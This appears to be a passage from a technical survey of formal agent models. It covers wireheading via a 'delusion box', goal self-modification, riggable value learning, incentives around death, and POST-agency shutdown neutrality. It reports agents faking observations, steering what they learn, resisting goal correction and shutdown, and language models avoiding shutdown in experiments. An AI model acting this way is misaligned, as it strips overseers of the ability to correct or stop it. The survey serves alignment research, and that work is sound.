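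### Scoring a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead has the agent infer a model of the environment from its history and then calculate utility from quantities in the model. In our game, the model would contain the real stock as well as the display. After a rewiring, the display shows 4 but the modelled stock is still 1, so two harvests have a total utility of 2. The honest policy is worth 3.2, so the agent leaves the display alone. It also has a reason to keep the display accurate if it needs the information to make good choices.

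The result is still a history utility function, because the agent infers its model from the history. But the designer no longer has to list the forbidden actions. Instead, the model has to predict which actions change the stock and which change only the display.

If the model is wrong, the protection can fail. An agent that believes rewiring really raises the stock to 4 values rewiring at 8 and does it. Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair.

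This reply shows that accuracy matters for every agent, but it may understate the difficulty of this case. Many ordinary errors lead to surprising observations that an agent can learn from if it survives. But an agent that mistakes the display for the stock will see exactly what it expected after rewiring. The designer also has to find the stock in a model the agent has built for itself, and that model can predict well without containing a variable with that label.

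### Which agents keep their goals?

Another shortcut for an agent that can reprogram itself is to replace its utility function. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 in every situation. Whether it uses the command depends on how the designer defined the value of a future.

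In their model, each action has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and which utility function it will have in the next cycle. They deliberately overestimate the agent's abilities by assuming that it can make essentially any such change at any time. They compare three definitions of value:

- **Hedonistic:** the agent scores each future cycle with the utility function it will have then.
- **Ignorant:** it uses its present utility function and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
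- **Realistic:** it uses its present utility function and predicts how the modified agent would act.

Everitt and colleagues use discounted sums over an endless life, but we can compare the definitions in harvest-or-invest with $m = 3$. Suppose the agent can switch to a utility function that gives 4 in every cycle regardless of what happens. After the switch it has no reason to prefer one action to another, and we assume it invests every time.

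| Definition of value | Keep the present goal | Switch goals in cycle 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3.2 | 12 |
| Ignorant | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Realistic | 3.2 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches because its new function gives it 4 in each of the three cycles. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to harvest in cycles 2 and 3 whether or not it switches, so it might switch by accident and ruin its later performance. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it sees that, if it switched, it could harvest at most once, in cycle 1, before its modified self started wasting every cycle.

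Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the realistic definition. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every action it takes after modifying itself is as good, by its original utility function, as the action the first policy would have chosen. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches. It also assumes the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and that its beliefs and utility function don't depend directly on the modifications.

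Hibbard had already shown that an agent need not modify its utility function, but his agent changed itself only if it strictly gained by doing so, so his result establishes only that one optimal policy leaves the utility function alone. This is also true of ignorant agents, even though a harmful change can be equally optimal for them. Everitt and colleagues rule out harmful changes under every optimal policy.

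Dewey's claim that a utility maximiser won't change its own $U$ is therefore correct under the realistic definition. His formula fits this definition if $P(h_m \mid h_{k-1} a_k)$ correctly predicts what a modified agent would do. If $P$ is computed as if the agent will always maximise the original $U$, the formula describes the ignorant agent. The claim also requires the weights on future cycles to be time consistent. A realistic agent with a moving window of three cycles would want to replace the window with a fixed end, because otherwise its later selves would keep investing and never harvest.

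Keeping a goal doesn't stop an agent from faking its observations. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess player might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Ring and Orseau similarly argue that the Gödel machine, a proposed agent that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is useful, would use the delusion box.

A stable goal is also a disadvantage if the goal is wrong, because a realistic agent resists attempts to correct its utility function. If learning consists of replacing one utility function with another, the agent may prefer to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Dewey's value learner avoids this conflict if its whole scoring rule, including the function $P(U \mid h_m)$, stays fixed and only the weights it gives to the utility functions change with the evidence.

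### When is it worth asking?

Suppose a value learner can complete only one of two tasks, A or B, and its user wants just one of them. The right task is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. At the start, A has a weight of 0.6 and B 0.4. Either task takes one cycle. The agent can also spend a cycle asking the user, whose answer is right 90% of the time.

If the agent guesses, it chooses A and expects 0.6. If it asks, it hears "A" with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. By Bayes' rule, the weight of A then rises to $0.54/0.58$, or about 0.93. It hears "B" with probability 0.42, and B's weight then rises to $0.36/0.42$, or about 0.86. Following the answer is therefore worth

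$$0.58 \times \frac{0.54}{0.58} + 0.42 \times \frac{0.36}{0.42} = 0.9.$$

With $m = 2$, the agent asks first and then does what the user said. With $m = 1$, it guesses, because it would have no time to use the answer. Like exploration in the earlier sections, asking is worthwhile when the agent has enough cycles left to benefit.

The result depends on using the weights the agent will have at the end. If the agent judged its later actions by its present weights, it would expect only 0.6 from doing A after hearing "A", and 0.4 from doing B after hearing "B". Asking would be worth $0.58 \times 0.6 + 0.42 \times 0.4 \approx 0.52$, so the agent would refuse to ask even with $m = 2$.

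Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this mistake the naive Cake or Death problem. His agent gives equal weight to two goals, baking cakes and killing people, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it scores outcomes with its present weights, asking which goal is right is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it causes three deaths without asking. If it used the weights it would have after hearing the answer, asking would be worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$.

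Armstrong also criticises Dewey for not distinguishing between worlds that look the same to the agent. The omission makes no difference as long as each candidate $U$ depends only on the history. But if the utility depends on hidden facts, the same facts may determine both which goal is right and how well the agent has done. The agent then has to average over possible worlds rather than average the goals and the results separately.

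In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study people and machines that are unsure of their own values. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. In their example, a baker and an arborist both want the same rare orange. At first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the baker needs the rind and the arborist needs the seeds, so both can gain from the right division.

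Suppose the baker values "divide the orange" at 0.5. Looking more closely, she sees two ways to divide it, one worth 0.9 to her and the other 0.1. If she had thought them equally likely, her original estimate was right on average, but she gains because she can now ask for the better one. London and Mohseni require an agent's present valuation of an option to equal the valuation it expects to have after reflection, as the baker's does here. They compare the best option after refinement with the best option before it, without deducting anything for the time spent. For an agent with $m = 1$, that time matters more than anything else, because a pause uses up its whole life.

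### Is a value learner just another utility maximiser?

An obvious objection to Dewey's value learner is that its weighted average is itself a function of the history. We can define

$$\bar U(h_m) = \sum_U P(U \mid h_m)\,U(h_m),$$

and the value learner becomes a utility maximiser with the fixed utility function $\bar U$. In the example with two tasks, this function gives the following values:

| Complete history | $\bar U$ if the agent does A | $\bar U$ if the agent does B |
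|---|---|---|
| No question asked | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| User answers "A" | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| User answers "B" | 0.14 | 0.86 |

An agent that just looked up these numbers would ask the same question and respond in the same way, without needing any concept of a right goal.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the longer formula is still useful for writing the function down. The designer gives two candidate goals and a rule for interpreting answers, and the agent calculates the table, which nobody could fill in by hand for a long life. The collapse also explains how a value learner can change its mind while keeping its goal, because $\bar U$ stays the same throughout. A realistic agent therefore has no reason to disable its own learning.

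The separate parts also show whether the learning makes sense. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) points out that we can't tell from the combined function $\bar U$ alone whether an agent can manipulate what it learns. The same $\bar U$ could come from a process that always gives $\bar U$ a weight of 1. That process learns nothing, so nobody could manipulate it, yet the agent would behave the same way. To judge whether the agent learns properly, we need to know which candidates the designer had in mind and what was supposed to count as evidence for them.

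A broader objection is that we can describe any agent as maximising some history utility. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, let $U(h_m)$ be 1 if every action in the history is the one $\pi$ would choose, and 0 otherwise. The policy is then optimal, even if it looks foolish. Everitt and colleagues use a similar construction with a utility for each cycle.

It follows that we can't predict an agent's behaviour just from knowing that it maximises a history utility. The agent that rewires its display and the one that leaves it alone both fit that description. Dewey's formula is more informative as a method of design, in which someone chooses $U$ without knowing the best policy and the agent then looks for that policy. A function that merely lists a policy's actions doesn't help, because the designer would have to find the best policy before writing the function.

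### Steering the evidence

A more serious problem arises if $P(U \mid h_m)$ isn't a proper posterior, that is, if the agent doesn't update its weights by Bayes' rule from a sound model of how the evidence arises. Suppose an easy goal and a hard goal are equally likely to be right. The agent can earn 1 if the right goal is the easy one and 0.7 if it is the hard one. Learning honestly which goal is right is worth

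$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85.$$

Now suppose the agent can jam the channel so that it always reports "easy". If the rule for the weights gives the reported goal a weight of 1, the agent expects to earn 1 by jamming the channel and pursuing the easy goal, so it jams the channel. A Bayesian agent would realise that a jammed report contains no information and would keep the weights at one half each. Pursuing the easy goal would then be worth only 0.5, so the agent would leave the channel alone.

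With a proper posterior, the agent can't expect to push the weights in any particular direction. For every policy $\pi$ and every candidate $U$,

$$\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid \pi)\,P(U \mid h_m) = P(U).$$

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's weights can change a great deal, as they did when the user answered "A" or "B", but their expected value has to stay the same. With the trusting rule, jamming breaks this condition because it raises the expected weight of the easy goal from 0.5 to 1. London and Mohseni impose a related condition on rational reflection. For Dewey's value learner, the designer has to build the condition into the rule for the weights.

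Even this condition doesn't prevent all manipulation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally gets a utility of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets 1 if its own side loses. "White should win" has an expected weight of one half with or without the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and plays to lose.

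Armstrong's 2015 paper gives a stronger condition that rules this out, which requires the expected weights to stay the same given any fact. Given that the coin lands heads and the agent plays white, the goal "white should win" has a weight of 1 without the swap and 0 with it, so the swap violates the condition. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies the condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

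### Asking the convenient parent

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties of a learning process. It is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected utility function. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each goal is to be right, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

$$P(U \mid h_m) = \sum_\nu P(U \mid \nu)\,w_\nu(h_m),$$

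where $w_\nu(h_m)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after the history. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones, such as the chess example, are influenceable.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor goal. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

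If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines which goal is correct, so no fixed fact about the world can determine it.

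A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss under every goal it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother scores 1 less than asking the father under either goal. The child still asks the mother, because it then scores 9 as a banker, but only 1 as a doctor if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss if it maximises its expected score.

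They also trained agents on a small grid with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step cost 0.1. They compared an ordinary learner, which adopted the first parent's answer, with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say. The table gives the values of the best policies:

| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the other learner |
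|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, but on either career | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what its mother will say, but its rule changes the weights only if it asks, so it makes a pointless trip to get the answer it wants. In the second case, it avoids asking because half the weight then stays on the banker goal.

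The comparison depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. When all four combinations are equally likely, the ordinary learner scores badly by this standard because it asks the father, who is closer. If the father's answer counted as correct, the same behaviour would be optimal. The experiment shows how an agent exploits a loose definition of its goal, but it doesn't establish which parent the designer should trust.

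Passing a formal test doesn't guarantee sensible goals either. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if we can choose new candidate goals and a large enough set of environments, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected utility functions, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. For independent parents, one of the new goals is "one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal". The counterpart learns facts about the world in the formal sense, but nobody would have chosen such goals.

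### Two ways to remove the incentive

The learner that follows the mother's hypothetical answer is an example of a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default policy and defining the right goal as the one the process would have learned under that policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. In the example with the jammed channel, the right goal would be the one the agent would have learned from an undisturbed report, so jamming would only destroy useful information.

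The agent then has to work out what would have happened in a situation that never arose, and the designer has to choose a good default policy. This also makes it harder to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid that, the designer has to define precisely in advance what counts as evidence, including what "asking" and "parent" mean.

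Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes another remedy, which compensates the agent for changes to its goal. Suppose the agent maximises $u$ and then receives a signal to maximise $v$ instead. Its new score is

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{the change happens}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{the change fails}].$$

The formula subtracts what the agent expects to earn under the new goal and adds what it would have expected to earn under the old one. If the easy goal would have earned 1 and the hard one will earn 0.7, a change from easy to hard gives an expected score of $0.7 - 0.7 + 1 = 1$, so the agent gains nothing by blocking or causing the change. Armstrong assumes a tiny chance that the signal fails permanently, so that the formula still makes sense when the change happens.

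An agent with this compensation pursues its present goal as if that goal would never change. It will therefore sacrifice anything that matters only under its later goal in exchange for a small gain now. It also has no reason to seek information about its goals. In the example with two tasks, if its present goal were to do A, it would do A at once, even with a second cycle available for asking. Armstrong suggests that a designer could add a separate preference for learning, but this would again give the agent a reason to influence its goals.

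## What if the agent can change how long it lives?

If every life lasts exactly $m$ cycles, adding the same constant to every reward does not change what the agent does, because every policy's total rises by $m$ times the constant. But when the agent's actions affect how many cycles it lives, adding a constant can change its choice. Suppose an agent can choose between ten cycles with a reward of 0.5 each and four cycles with a reward of 1 each. The totals are 5 and 4, so it chooses the longer life. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes the totals 0 and 2, so it chooses the shorter one.

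The order reverses if the designer subtracts more than 1/6 from every reward. Adding a positive constant to every reward gives the agent more reason to stay alive, and subtracting one gives it less. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number still doesn't change the order.

### Two ways to model an early end

One way to model an early end is an absorbing state, which the agent can enter but never leave. Once the agent enters it, the environment produces the same "death percept" in every later cycle, whatever the agent does. The life still formally runs to cycle $m$. The reward in this percept determines how good or bad it is to die, and the observation doesn't matter.

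The other way is to let the percepts stop. In the earlier examples, the probabilities of the next percept added up to 1. In a semimeasure they may add up to less. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the chance of death in cycle $k$:

$$L_\mu(h_{k-1}a_k) = 1 - \sum_{e_k} \mu(e_k \mid h_{k-1}a_k).$$

If the only two possible percepts have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, then with probability 0.2 no percept arrives and the agent dies. The interaction ends there because a policy needs a percept before it can give the next action. AIXI has to work with semimeasures because some programs in its Bayesian mixture eventually stop printing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance.

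Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if the death percept has a reward of 0. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second one that assigns this probability to the death percept. Every policy has the same value in both, because the death percept adds only zeros to the sum of rewards. An agent that uses a semimeasure therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though its designer never set one.

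This explains the reversal in the opening example. We can write the shorter life as four cycles with a reward of 1 and six with a reward of 0. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from all ten rewards, the totals are 0 for the longer life and −1 for the shorter one, so the longer life is still better by 1. The order changed in the opening example because the designer subtracted 0.5 only in the cycles when the agent was alive.

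### Rewards above and below zero

Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately when some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, death is the best possible outcome, so the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent prefers to die when the highest total reward it can expect from then on is below zero.

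These theorems cover only certain death, so an agent with positive rewards may still take risks. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 3 with probability 0.5 and otherwise kills the agent before it is rewarded. In the last cycle, the risky action has the higher expected reward, 1.5 against 1. One cycle earlier, the risky action is worth $0.5 \times (3 + 1.5) = 2.25$, while the safe action is worth $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$. The agent therefore takes the safe action until its last cycle, when it takes the risky one. If the designer subtracts 2 from both rewards, the safe action gives −1 and the risky one gives 1 if the agent survives, so the agent takes the risky action in every cycle. With $m = 10$, its chance of surviving all ten cycles falls from one half to about one in a thousand.

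Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that becomes capable enough to end its own operation would then do so instead of improving itself further. The designer wouldn't have to define a forbidden level of ability or check for it. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that an agent that shuts itself down at once is fairly safe but not very useful.

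### Survival makes the world look safe

An agent that has to learn about its environment can't learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one kills it with probability 0.1 in each cycle and the other never does. It first estimates its risk of dying at 5% per cycle. Each cycle it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous world, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After it survives 20 cycles, the dangerous world has about 11% of the total weight and the estimated risk is about 1.1%, but if the agent is in the dangerous world, the risk in the next cycle is still 10%.

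Martin and colleagues prove that this happens generally. As long as the agent survives, its belief in a dangerous environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe version of the same environment. AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it takes, tends to zero whatever the true risk is. The limit applies only if the agent lives forever, which has probability zero if the risk stays at 10%. For a finite life, the gradual decline in the estimate matters more, because it can make the agent accept dangers it would have avoided if it had known the true odds.

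Surviving doesn't teach the agent that every action is safe. If the only danger is a cliff and the agent never jumps, both worlds predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change. The agent can keep believing that jumping would kill it.

### Agents whose code can be overwritten

Death can also mean that the agent's program no longer works as before. In their paper on the delusion box, which lets an agent fake its own percepts, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They call this mortality and ask how it affects the same four types of agent.

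Ring and Orseau find that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, meaning to keep its code intact. An agent that can use the delusion box to set its reward to 1 in every cycle earns the same whatever else it does, so its total reward depends only on how many cycles its program lasts. It therefore has a strong reason to protect itself, even though its designer never gave it survival as a goal.

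A goal-seeker that scores only when its observations show success needs to survive until they do, whether the success is real or faked. The knowledge-seeking agent has to keep functioning to learn more.

### Missing probability as ignorance

If a goal is a sum of rewards, the obvious score for a life that stops early is the sum so far. Other goals don't specify a score for a shortened life. For example, the agent in an earlier section scored 1 for choosing the same action in both of its cycles and 0 otherwise. That rule doesn't cover a life that ends after the single action L.

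Cole Wyeth and Hutter describe two solutions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The designer can give every unfinished history its own utility, which treats the missing probability as death. The designer can instead treat it as ignorance, because a program that stops printing percepts has failed to predict what comes next, but the world may well go on. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death.

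If the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent's model is compatible with every way of distributing it over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which for bounded utilities equals the lowest expected utility under any of these distributions. The agent therefore assumes the worst wherever its model makes no prediction.

They give an example with two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half of the time no percept arrives and the interaction ends. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We can compare three ways of treating the missing probability:

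| Interpretation | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent in the second row assumes a reward of 1 in every cycle after the predictions stop, because this is the lowest reward the environment can give. The agent in the third row ignores the gap. An agent that thinks it might die takes action 1, while the other two take action 2.

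If the lowest possible reward is 0, the first two interpretations give the same values, because death and the worst continuation both give a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for discounted sums of rewards that are never negative. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, an agent that treats the missing probability as death seeks it, while one that assumes the worst avoids it, expecting a reward of −1 in every later cycle. If the agent assumes the worst, adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change its choices, because all the histories it considers have the same length.

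The worst-case value is also easier to compute, at least in theory. If a program can approximate the utility function and the probabilities from below, it can also approximate the worst-case value from below. This generally isn't possible for the value under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. But the advantage doesn't directly improve the known results on how hard it is to compute a nearly optimal AIXI.

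Assuming the worst also limits what a designer can express, because an unfinished history is then always worth as much as its worst completion. A designer who wants an early end to count as a good outcome has to treat that end as death. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

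A designer might try to set the rewards so that the agent has no reason to prolong or shorten its life. In the opening example, subtracting 1/6 from each reward makes both lives worth 10/3. But if either life then becomes even slightly better, the agent prefers it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) cites two theorems showing that, under conditions that seem harmless, agents are rarely indifferent about when people shut them down.

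Thornley proposes a different kind of agent, with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of cycles before shutdown. The definition has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of lives of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two lives of different lengths.

Here, "preference" refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. In the opening example, it would therefore choose between the two lives at random. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect its preferences, because it only has preferences between lives with the same number of rewards.

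No single utility function can describe such preferences. In Thornley's ice cream comparison, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A utility function would have to give pistachio the same value as both kinds of mint, so it couldn't rank one mint above the other. A large enough improvement to one flavor would make most people prefer it, but no improvement to one of two lives of different lengths, however large, makes a POST agent prefer that life.

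### Would the agent resist shutdown?

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses randomly between long and short lives need not resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent outside the laboratory never chooses between lives of known length. Whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late, so every action gives some probability to each possible length. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never correct this by Bayes' rule. POST lets the agent prefer one uncertain prospect to another if both give positive probability to the same set of lengths.

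The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If a wheel picks which of five ice cream flavours you get and you don't care which, you won't pay the seller to bias it. A POST agent has no preference between different lengths of life, so it won't give anything up to make a longer or shorter life more likely. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

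In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting costs one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Life of one cycle | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 |
| Life of two cycles | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 |
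| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. For the same reason, it won't give up paperclips to bring its shutdown forward.

The argument depends on resistance reducing the number of paperclips the agent makes in a life of a given length, which Thornley states as a separate condition. If resisting didn't change that number, both actions would be equally good at each length, and Neutrality wouldn't determine what the agent does. If resisting increased it, the agent might well resist.

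Another worry is that incomplete preferences can make an agent lose out in a series of trades. Someone might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, without preferring either flavour in each swap, and end up with a flavour they like less than the first. An agent that foresaw this might change its own preferences to make them complete. Thornley replies that the agent can instead stick to a plan, such as never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but Thornley's reply only requires that an agent can do so.

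### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce random choices, because every MDP has a best policy that is deterministic. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore prevented their agents from remembering earlier choices. The agents collected coins on small grids. In one grid, a run ended after four steps, or after eight if the agent pressed a button. The best coin the agent could collect was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

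The agent played the same grid 64 times in a row without being able to tell one run from another. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earned a reward of

$$0.9^{\,n-(i-1)/L} \times \frac{c}{C}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of earlier runs of the same length, $L$ is the number of possible lengths, and $C$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. For example, after two short runs, the first factor is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. This factor rewards variety, but the agent can't alternate between lengths because it doesn't know what it did before. Thornley and colleagues prove that every best policy chooses each length equally often on average and collects as much as possible in a run of that length.

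They score agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. After 131,072 runs, their agents had learned to be useful and neutral. Learning to collect coins effectively didn't take these agents many more runs than it took agents with an ordinary reward.

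These agents learned each grid separately. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen in training. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained each agent for 100 million steps:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
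| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The new reward raised usefulness by 11% for PPO and 17% for A2C, which surprised the researchers. On the training grids, the agents with the ordinary reward were more useful, so the new reward seems to have helped mainly with unfamiliar grids.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on 2,048 written tasks in which the model chooses when it will be shut down and how well it will do its work. On 7 October 2026 they reported that the order of the answer options had partly driven their earlier results. They had repeated the experiments with larger models, a random order of options and time to reason before answering. In four models, the new reward raised neutrality to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for the ordinary reward. Because they estimated neutrality from eight answers per task,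 even a fair coin would average only about 0.90, so the best model was close to the maximum. Usefulness was at least 0.99 in all four.

The models then faced tasks in which they could give up some score to influence when they were shut down. In one, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9. By spending time on a script, it could reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but this lowered the scores to 1 and 7. The script raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would not write it. The share of answers that gave up score to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with the new reward than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points lower when the expected gain was small.

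This is evidence that the training affects a kind of choice it didn't include. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent never makes such sacrifices, and the reductions are modest given that the models had learned to choose between lengths almost at random. Learning to randomise between known lengths evidently doesn't guarantee Neutrality when the length is uncertain.

### Is neutrality worth its cost?

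Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. The agent can collect one coin in the shorter run and ten in the longer one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 5.5 on average, yet both have the maximum usefulness score. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins.

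Thornley and colleagues chose this definition of usefulness because, if all coins counted equally, the most useful agent would always choose the longer life, and an advanced agent with that preference might resist shutdown. An agent whose lifetime is uncertain doesn't have to choose its length at random, and it can still do good work in whatever time it has. But it may neglect sensible maintenance. If an empty battery counts as the end of its life, a neutral robot won't spend time recharging just to work longer.

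Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax evader who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The evader ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses the similar case of a car owner who refuses to pay \$10 to protect his windscreen because, whether or not it gets smashed, he will be \$10 better off if he hasn't paid. The car owner makes a mistake because he would rather pay and keep his windscreen intact. The neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because the agent's user may want it to live longer.

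The two also disagree about how much the proposal is needed. Thorstad argues that an agent with some concern for human wishes would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing is dangerous. Thornley thinks training may fail to produce such concern because human preferences are complex. Thornley also thinks it is easier to teach an agent to choose randomly between lifetimes of different lengths.

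Thorstad finds the experimental evidence of resistance to shutdown weak. In one study he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that continuing with the maths problems would have done no significant harm.

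## Does a short horizon limit what an agent will try to do?

Thornley's neutral agents may plan far ahead and still have no reason to prolong their lives. A simpler idea is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. A plan that brings reward only after the horizon is worth nothing to the agent, so if the horizon is short, the agent should have no reason to gather money or influence for use after it ends. This reasoning is sound for a formal agent that can't gain control of its rewards before its horizon ends. It is weaker when the agent can gain control quickly, and weaker still for a trained system, whose aims may differ from its training objective.

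### When preparing pays

Suppose an agent can prepare for the future at a cost of $c$ in the present cycle. From $d$ cycles later, the preparation raises its reward by $g$ in every cycle. If the agent's horizon is $n$ cycles, counting the present one, it enjoys the gain in $n - d$ of them. It therefore prepares only if

$$(n-d)\,g > c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > d + \frac{c}{g}.$$

If preparing loses the agent 2 units of reward and then gains it 0.5 per cycle after a delay of 3 cycles, the agent needs a horizon of at least 8 to prepare. With the same loss and delay, an agent with a horizon of 3 or less won't prepare, however large the gain is. But a large gain that arrives in the next cycle can justify the loss even with a horizon of 2. If preparing loses no reward, an agent whose horizon ends before the gain arrives is indifferent to preparing.

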